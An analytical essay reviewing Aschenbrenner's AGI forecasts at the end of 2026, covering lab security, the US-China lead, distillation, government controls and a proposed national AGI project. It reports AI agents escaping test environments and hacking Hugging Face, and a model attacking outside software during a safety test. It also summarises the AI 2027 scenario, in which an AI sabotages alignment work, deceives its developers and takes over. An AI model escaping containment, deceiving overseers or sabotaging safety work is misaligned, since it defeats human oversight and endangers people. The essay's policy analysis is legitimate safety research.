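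The labs have improved their security, but not to that standard. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced what it calls ASL-3 protections with its strongest model at the time. They include more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as a model's weights. Anthropic designed the protections to stop attackers without state backing, which puts the goal near RAND's level 3, and said the protections did not cover state programs specifically targeting the company.

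Parrack (2026) wrote in October, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, that the leading labs were still not on track to withstand attacks by a state. Parrack works at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. His source was the RAND report, so his evidence is as old as the essays. Outsiders can read a lab's security goals but mostly cannot check whether it meets them.

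The clearest security failures of 2026 came from inside a lab. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned agent activity. An agent escaping is a different problem from a spy breaking in, and model weights may be better protected than test environments. But Aschenbrenner also wanted security to be the first defense against misaligned systems, and these test environments fell far short of the isolation he had in mind.

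The confirmed thefts involve designs and code, not the weights of a leading model. Besides the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner mentions. Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

China's published models still trail the American ones, which is weak evidence that no Chinese company has been building on a stolen copy of the latest American model. But a state that had stolen the weights would have good reason to hide it, and Aschenbrenner notes that the unknown software flaws spies exploit take seven years on average to be discovered.

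Strict security would also hinder alignment research. Aschenbrenner answers the general complaint about delay by arguing that a 10% slowdown may hurt one lab against its American competitors, but the country does better with 90% of its speed and its secrets intact. That argument works for capabilities, where the aim is to stay ahead. But alignment research also needs critics who don't share a lab's assumptions, and a sealed project would shut them out first. Aschenbrenner himself was fired after sharing a safety document with outsiders. A government could clear some outsiders to work at the secure site. Others could study open-weight models, which anyone can download, but those would not be the system that people were about to trust. Strict security is probably still justified once a stolen model could start an intelligence explosion. Keeping safety findings secret is much harder to justify,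 since a lab usually loses little by sharing them.

### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually estimate the lead by measuring how much earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's test scores. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead, with the best closed models, which are American.

On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Raschka found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers could already use the model on October 23, when the gap was 52 days. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every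 day until the next Chinese release, so its size depends on the date of measurement.

Averages over longer periods are more useful. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, as measured on its own general index. An earlier Epoch estimate, which Mahmood cited in testimony to a House committee, put Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023. The two figures compare slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that the gap has narrowed.

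Scores on public tests probably make Chinese models look closer than they are. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The gap also looks longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the closed models had six to seven months earlier.

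UK AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model trailed the frontier by four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven months on a simulated attack against a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But the longer test may be the better guide, because an automated AI researcher would have to keep a long project going. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

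All these estimates use public release dates, but Aschenbrenner's lead depends on the models labs have in-house, where automated researchers would be working before any customer could use them. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs typically held back their best models three months longer than Chinese labs do, a four-month public gap would mean a real lead of seven months. The estimates could instead overstate the lead if a Chinese company has a closed model that is better than any open-weight one.

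People who follow the competition closely give similar estimates. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months.

Chinese companies have made this measurement easy by publishing their weights. A leader that doesn't know how capable its rival is may be afraid to pause, but the United States can test the best Chinese models within days of their release. This access may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that Chinese firms have begun to make money from that dependence. A Chinese government project would presumably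 publish nothing.

### Distillation

Chinese companies also have a way to close the gap without breaking into American labs, called distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, defined it as prompting one AI model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. This is useful because good training data is scarce and a strong model can write large amounts of it. American labs also distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object to competitors distilling them through customer accounts, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

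Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House science office described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

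Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a November Reuters report. Distillation is standard and not itself illegal, but their defense doesn't address the complaint about the accounts.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee agrees with the official, and also faults American firms for helping to supply Chinese developers with training data. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes a more specific argument in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025,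 which the institute thinks is better explained by copying each American release than by independent work. It suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

That inference is shaky because Chinese labs would also stay a few months behind if they quickly reproduced ideas that American products reveal, as DeepSeek probably did with reasoning models. Anthropic has asked for tighter export controls on the same grounds, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), but it competes with the companies it accuses.

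Better evidence may come in 2027. In November 2026 the US government and the labs acted against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, suggests that these measures will extend the lead to nine months, from between three and six. If the lead does grow, at least one of the three measures was important, but it will be hard to tell which because they came at about the same time.

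Aschenbrenner did not discuss distillation in the *Situational Awareness* essay on security. Protecting the weights and methods does not prevent it, because distillation uses a model's outputs, which the labs sell. In the essay on China, he did note that one Chinese model had copied the design of an open Meta model with only a few lines changed.

Leaving out distillation weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it might seem to. Rivals can't distill a stronger model until it is on sale, and their copy is usually weaker. If a lab kept its automated researchers in-house during an intelligence explosion, rivals would have no outputs to train on. Distillation therefore shortens the present lead more than the one Aschenbrenner wants to use for alignment. It could still put China in a better position when the intelligence explosion starts. CNAS warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from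 each generation of American models just as AI begins to speed up AI research.

### The lead in computing power

Aschenbrenner thought China could match the United States by stealing its algorithms and building more computing capacity. China adds electricity capacity much faster, and he expected its less advanced chips to be good enough. So far his forecast about building has been wrong.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and its chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the chips running there equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.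 They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing two sites can mislead, and two other Chinese data centers may be slightly larger than Horinger. The national figures are less lopsided but still favor the United States. In the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one. Counting by country leaves the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's share.

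This changes the calculation of how much of its lead the United States could use, which assumed that China would move as fast. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times faster with equally capable models. At that rate, if China stole an automated researcher at the start of the intelligence explosion, it would need about 23 months to finish what an American lab finished in 12, leaving the American lab about 11 months ahead.

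Parrack's two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. On that basis, the American lab could give half its computing power to alignment and still do capabilities research about a third faster than its rival. A theft would then erase the American lead on that day, but the United States could still build a new one.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would go so well. China could steal the next model too, and if it stole a new one every few months, it would never fall far behind. Parrack himself raises the objection that China could pool its companies' chips in one project while the American labs went on competing. And if American labs really did research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown in 2026, but in cybersecurity it was shorter than in 2025. Perhaps distillation and published ideas have offset the American advantage,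 or perhaps, as Parrack expects, computing power will matter more once AI systems do most of the research.

### Two months or two years

Nearly all the estimates of the lead lie between three and ten months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month case than to his two-year case. A six-month pause would put the United States behind if its lead were four months, and leave it three months ahead if its lead were nine. Unreleased models might add to either figure, but nobody outside the labs can say how much. In the security essay, Aschenbrenner considers a lead of one to two years a reasonable margin for safety. A nine-month lead is three months short of that range, and a four-month lead is eight months short.

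The lead could still grow. Anthropic considers both a commanding American lead and a near-tie possible by 2028, depending mainly on whether Washington tightens its controls on chips and distillation. Better security would take longest. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that securing model weights against a determined state would probably take years, and there is no public evidence that any lab has done it.

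## How does the forecast stand at the end of 2026?

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to supply that security by taking over the research some time between late 2026 and 2028. That period has only just begun. His forecasts about the technology were for earlier dates and have mostly held up. The government has begun to control the strongest models, though in a way he did not describe.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
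| --- | --- | --- |
| AI brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Roughly met, largely by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Met |
| Terrifying demonstrations, such as autonomous hacking | Before the project | Happened in 2026 |
| Automated engineers speed up AI research 1.5 to 2 times | 2026/27 | Probably met at Anthropic |
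| A somber Washington asks for an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | A commission asked in 2024, the government has not; a year left |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Open |
| Labs merge, Congress spends trillions, democracies form a coalition | 2027/28 | None so far; one to two years left |
| Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

### The forecasts that have come due

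Three people graded the essays in the first half of 2026. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Claude check the main claims in March, with Google's Gemini looking for mistakes. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, Edison (2026), a forum user who also worked with Claude, graded eight predictions in June and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) used evidence up to May 21. All three found the technology forecasts doing better than the political ones, and all three finished before June 12, when the government made its most forceful move so far.

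Models reached expert-level problem solving when Aschenbrenner expected them to. When he was writing, Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Dubach reports a score of 94.3% by May 2026.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looked too high in the spring, when Harris put the best available figure at $60 billion a year. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. By his later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion in July. Aschenbrenner was right about the amount but partly wrong about who would earn it, since he had written of "big tech companies".

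The one forecast Edison rated "wrong" is Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models would fade. In a note to *The Project*, he wrote that the useful open models would be "a couple years behind", but they are only months behind. The very best models are still closed, as one reader objected, but Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy to keep rivals well behind, and a rival can now download a model close to the best.

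Dubach attributes the split between technology and politics to Aschenbrenner's choice to tell one story with dates instead of giving probabilities. Dubach thinks this works for things that follow steady trends, such as computing power and electricity demand, but works badly for elections and alliances. That seems right, though the political deadlines are also later, so Aschenbrenner has had less chance to be proved correct on them.

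### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important forecast for the alignment argument is the start of the intelligence explosion. Outsiders had little evidence about it until METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

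METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The doubling could be much smaller or larger. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. AI agents also do best on tasks with clear answers, as Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work showed. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could speed up other AI developers.

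METR's central estimate fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 1.5-to-2-times speed-up for 2026/27. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8 times. The comparison is rough, because METR measured how fast models improve, while Aschenbrenner forecast how fast research gets done. The tenfold pace he expects in 2028/29 would be five times the doubled pace.

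METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes an extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. This matches Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, but the extrapolation rests on a few data points from one company, so it shows only that his date is still credible.

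This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. Officials who rely on public information could therefore miss the start of the acceleration. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

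Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading the November report, that Anthropic seemed to have passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

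On November 10 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its planned public share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. If the acceleration lies mostly ahead, the company still has time to prepare for it with alignment work, but if Cotra is right, some of that time has gone. Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged whether it had met it, and decided how much of the evidence to publish. In Aschenbrenner's plan, a government chain of command would make that judgment.

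### Washington's response

Aschenbrenner thought a frightening demonstration would spur Washington to act, and "autonomously hacking critical systems" was one of his examples. In April 2026 Anthropic announced something close to that example, a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump signed an executive order in response within two months, but the government did not start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

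In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies under defense rules. This resembles Aschenbrenner's contractor model. The recommendation is the closest official version of The Project, but it did not mention alignment or any reason to slow down, the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that was supposed to make the project safer.

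Congress did not take up the idea of a government AGI project. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science, and left the AI companies as they were. Dubach found that by May 2026 no labs had merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Later accounts of the government's measures don't describe either, or a government-run AGI program. Private investors paid for the data centers instead. One venture, Stargate, announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years. Since the companies can raise such sums themselves, the government has one less way to draw them into a joint project.

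The coalition of democracies has not formed either. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner asked rhetorically, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" The Trump administration has since approved the export of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

The US government has been fighting Anthropic, one of the companies it would have to merge. Since February the Defense Department has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. Anthropic is also preparing to go public. The government could still force a merger in a real emergency, but Aschenbrenner imagined that the companies would join more or less willingly.

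### The June measures

The June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. By its terms, the order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

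Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the public lost access to both models until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The administration allowed a broad launch on July 8.

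Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to licensing. He accepts that no single step creates a license, but says the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a company may release a model. He thinks other companies cannot treat a request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion about the order in June.

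A company that waits for the government's approval before a launch is behaving as if it needed a license. The administration can fairly reply that, legally, it does not require one, because the order rules out mandatory licensing, OpenAI agreed to the delay, and the Anthropic case used existing export powers.

Unlike most licensing systems, this one has no published rules. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and has kept it secret. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing over its request for information about the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with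 foreign governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models and has produced much of the best public evidence on how they misbehave. If the framework stopped American companies from sharing unreleased models with the institute, it would remove one of the few outside checks on alignment and one of the few working parts of the coalition Aschenbrenner hoped for.

The published order contains nothing about alignment. Its tests measure how well a model can hack, so a model that lied to its users but hacked no better than older ones would not be covered. The government let Mythos 5 return on July 1, and later that month the model attacked a stranger's software project during the British institute's test. A hacking score would have shown that Mythos 5 was capable of the attack, but not that it would carry it out. The secret framework may go further, but Saif Khan, who advised the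 Biden administration on technology, doubts that the government is equipped to do so. According to PYMNTS, he said that it had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, and that approvals were "almost vibes-based".

### Who could spend the lead now?

Aschenbrenner wanted one body to hold the American lead and decide when to use part of it for alignment. The government has instead gained influence over the release of finished models. While a release is on hold, the company can keep training its next model and use the unreleased one for its own research. The most important steps of an intelligence explosion would take place inside the labs, before any release.

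OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19. There is no public sign that either company had to stop training or move computing power to alignment. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. If so, the United States is giving up some of its lead without getting any alignment research in return.

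The delay Aschenbrenner had in mind comes before a training run whose safety tests look ambiguous. The government has no published power to order one, and the June order expressly creates no permit requirement for developing or releasing models. Each company decides for itself whether to wait. As Aschenbrenner argued, a company that waits alone loses its place to an American competitor, so no company can use the national lead to delay on its own.

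A different kind of licensing could solve this without a merger. If every American lab needed approval before a large training run, and approval depended on evidence of alignment, all of them would wait together. The government would have to inspect work inside the labs and would need alignment tests good enough to justify a refusal. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. His proposal is closer to Aschenbrenner's three-month delay than anything in force, but it still mainly covers finished models.

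Aschenbrenner rejected regulation. He thought it might suit a slower world, but that managing an intelligence explosion would be "more like fighting a war" than like pushing safety standards through a bureaucracy. The events of June partly support him, since the government dealt with Mythos by emergency order rather than through an established procedure. But they also show that officials can intervene quickly without running the labs.

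Aschenbrenner would say it is too early to rule out The Project. He expects governments to move late and then all at once, as Congress did in 2020, when it went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. On that view, the lack of a merged lab in 2026 is weak evidence about whether one will exist in 2028. This makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline.

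Aschenbrenner wrote that the government should step in a couple of years before AGI, to give it time to secure the labs, prepare its officials and get a merged lab working. If AI research is close to full automation by the end of 2027, those two years began at the end of 2025. A project that started in 2028 could still fit his forecast, but he warned that the secrets and weights would already have been stolen by then.

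## Would a government project spend its lead on safety?

Even if the project started in time, with the secrets still safe and a lead worth having, someone inside it would have to give up part of that lead for alignment work. Aschenbrenner thinks officials are more likely to do that than the heads of private companies, though he is not sure they would do it well.

### Why he wants officials in charge

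Aschenbrenner doubts that Americans can trust their lives to the labs' promises to put safety first when the time comes. His Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had pledged. In *Situational Awareness* he describes the labs as startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and expects at least some of them to neglect safety during the intelligence explosion, while a careful lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

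Aschenbrenner imagines officials weighing a three-month delay because the alignment measurements are ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. He thinks a choice like this needs a wartime chain of command because regulators would be too slow. A company would have the alignment data, but it might never see the intelligence reports, and it couldn't order its competitors to wait.

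Aschenbrenner also worries that whoever commands a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. A chief executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI systems would be doing most of their work. He compares leaving a chief executive in charge to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. Democratic governments already control weapons that could destroy their own countries, and constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept that power in check. He writes that the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed when first tested, presumably meaning OpenAI's nonprofit board and its failed attempt to remove Altman.

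Part of this argument also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. If AI systems can replace the employees who might have refused to help a chief executive seize power, they can also replace the soldiers who might have refused a president. The old checks would then depend on whether developers had made the systems obey the law. Obeying the law is one of the side constraints alignment is supposed to instill, so the government's chain of command would itself depend on successful alignment.

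Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and he calls its competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. But he argues that leaving superintelligence to startups is much closer to "praying for the best" than people usually admit. Several critics think a national security project would be even less able to slow down than startups.

### The framing that builds the lead

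Gideon Futerman, who researches existential risks, made this criticism in 2024 using a theory from international relations. According to the theory, politicians *securitize* an issue when they declare it a threat to survival and their audience accepts this. Extraordinary measures then become acceptable, as lockdowns did during Covid.

Futerman stresses that the size of a danger doesn't decide whether it gets this treatment. If a country builds a coal plant near its border and the pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country, nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five people there, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

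It also matters whether politicians present a technology as a threat to their nation or to all of humanity. A threat to the nation calls for outmatching its rivals, while a threat to humanity calls for restraint on every side. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten cases, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that great powers failed to act together when the national framing prevailed. After the Second World War, for example, they came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb, and the plans to put atomic energy under international control failed.

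Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear nonproliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes for the humanity framing. Ten cases is a small sample, and causation may run the other way, because governments that already distrust each other will tend to choose the national framing. Sears's finding is still a reason to ask which framing *Situational Awareness* encourages.

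Futerman thinks the answer is clear. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly describes the danger that AGI poses to humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, and Aschenbrenner did devote a whole essay to superalignment. Futerman's main objection is about what would happen inside a government that adopted the national framing:

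1. The Project would need trillions of dollars, a merger of competing companies and wartime secrecy. Politicians would accept all this only if they saw AGI as a matter of national survival.
2. Once they saw it that way, they would equate being ahead with being safe. They would feel they were in a race even if no rival was close.
3. Spending the lead on alignment would then look like giving up some of the country's safety. To do it, officials would have to see the AI system as a threat in its own right.
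4. Somebody would therefore have to undo the national framing just when it had the strongest hold on the government.

Futerman also says the essays help bring about what they claim to predict, because The Project is unlikely unless people come to see AGI in national terms. The essays' influence so far looks modest, since the government has not started a project.

His argument leaves open that officials might spend the lead on safety if they came to fear the AI itself. Security establishments have accepted military disadvantages to keep control of their own weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could fire them without a code from higher command, even though a locked weapon takes longer to use. An official who understood superalignment might see an AI system that ignores its instructions as the same kind of problem.

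Official policy shows little sign of this fear. The commission that recommended a Manhattan-style AGI program in 2024 gave no safety reason to slow down, and the published order of June 2026 calls for tests of hacking ability only.

### The Manhattan Project and the missile gap

Futerman gives two examples of a security establishment that thought it was in a race when it wasn't.

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program had barely moved beyond laboratory research. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. Futerman is right that the project did not slow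 down when it lost its rival.

But the United States was still at war with Japan, so it still had a use for the bomb, and nobody was asking the project to delay for safety. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they ruled that out by calculation, which took little time. Officials never faced a safety concern that would take a long delay to resolve, so the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of how they would have responded to one.

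The missile gap is a closer parallel to Aschenbrenner's problem. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American politicians and intelligence analysts believed that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

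A government that underestimates its lead will not spend it on safety. American intelligence took about four years to correct its overestimate of Soviet missiles, while Aschenbrenner expects the whole intelligence explosion to take about one. The United States still cooperated with the Soviet Union while ahead in missiles, signing a treaty in 1963 that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

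### What the bureaucracy would have to get right

Bensinger, who wants an international halt, objects that the plan requires a giant bureaucracy to act with extreme precision. Many of its staff would not be the best in the field, and some would inevitably hold mistaken beliefs about AGI and alignment. He compares the task to opening a thirty-digit combination lock within a few years, when getting 28 digits right is not enough and finding them requires inventing several new fields of science.

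He thinks governments could manage a ban more easily because they often ban things and copy one another's laws. A ban also wouldn't need to be precise to work. One that covered more AI than necessary would sacrifice some benefits but still prevent superintelligence, whereas an alignment method that is almost right might fail completely.

Defenders of Aschenbrenner's approach reply that a ban also leaves little room for error, because a small lapse in enforcement could lead to catastrophe while chips and algorithms keep improving. People's views on this depend mostly on how likely they think disaster is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% will probably see a worldwide ban as a bigger gamble than the project, while someone who puts it at 90% will see the project as the bigger gamble.

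The bureaucracy objection is much weaker as a reason to leave the work to private labs, which would have to solve the same alignment problem in the same few years. The labs do have the advantage that their decision-makers understand the systems. A government project could hire the same researchers, but their warnings would have to pass through more layers of officials before anyone acted on them.

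Unlike labs, officials don't lose customers by waiting. Each lab currently judges itself, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A government project would remove commercial pressure but add the national pressure Futerman describes. Aschenbrenner's preference for the government therefore makes sense only if commercial pressure is stronger, and he offers no evidence that it is.

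### One project or several

The government could also make the labs coordinate without merging them. Forethought, where Parrack works, compared a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

| Issue | What a single project would change | What could offset the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing among Western labs | It would mostly end | Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could curb racing without a merger |
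| Lead over China | The project could pool Western computing power and move faster | Bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might speed up or try to sabotage it |
| Theft | Attackers would have fewer targets, and the government could help defend them | Spies might attack earlier and try harder, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect |
| Power | One organization, close to the government, would have far more of it | Officials could write in checks, but could later abandon them |

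A bigger lead can reduce racing, because the leader can slow down later without falling behind. But Forethought warns that merging the labs might make a pause politically harder even if the lead grew. A government that had persuaded the country to merge the labs to beat China would struggle to explain why the merged lab had stopped. Futerman reaches nearly the same conclusion using securitization theory.

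Competition also creates some incentives for safety that a single project would lose. Labs have reason to examine one another's models and publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their rivals. If customers want safer systems and can recognize them, labs also have reason to build them.

On the other hand, each additional project adds another chance of failure. If each of four projects has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the projects share methods and blind spots, they will tend to fail together, and the figure will be closer to 10%. A merger would therefore reduce the overall danger unless the merged project were much more reckless than the separate ones.

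Forethought's researchers think a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but they are very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

They also doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that The Project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice its training cost, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also protect its interests through contracts, as it does with other defense suppliers.

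Forethought suggests a licensing system that would make all the labs wait together, because a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. It also suggests centralizing only initial training and safety testing, after which private companies would adapt and sell the models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments, an idea the organization doesn't currently plan to pursue further.

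For alignment, a merger's main advantage over an approval body is that it pools computing power. If pooling doubled what the leading lab had, the project could give half to alignment and continue capabilities research at the lab's old pace, without spending any of the project's lead.

### A committee with ambiguous evidence

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines a committee facing a decision like the one Aschenbrenner describes. By late 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that does most of its research. The safety team finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its network, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up signs of deception. But nobody has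 caught it doing anything wrong, and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario follows both choices.

In one version, the committee votes six to four to continue. The staff retrain Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed humanity.

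In the other version, the vote is six to four for slowing down. The company locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and brings in outside researchers, who prove that Agent-4 has been deceiving its developers. The company shuts it down and builds new models that reason in readable English. The president makes other American labs turn over their computing power, so the country stays ahead. Humans keep control, but a handful of people now have enormous power.

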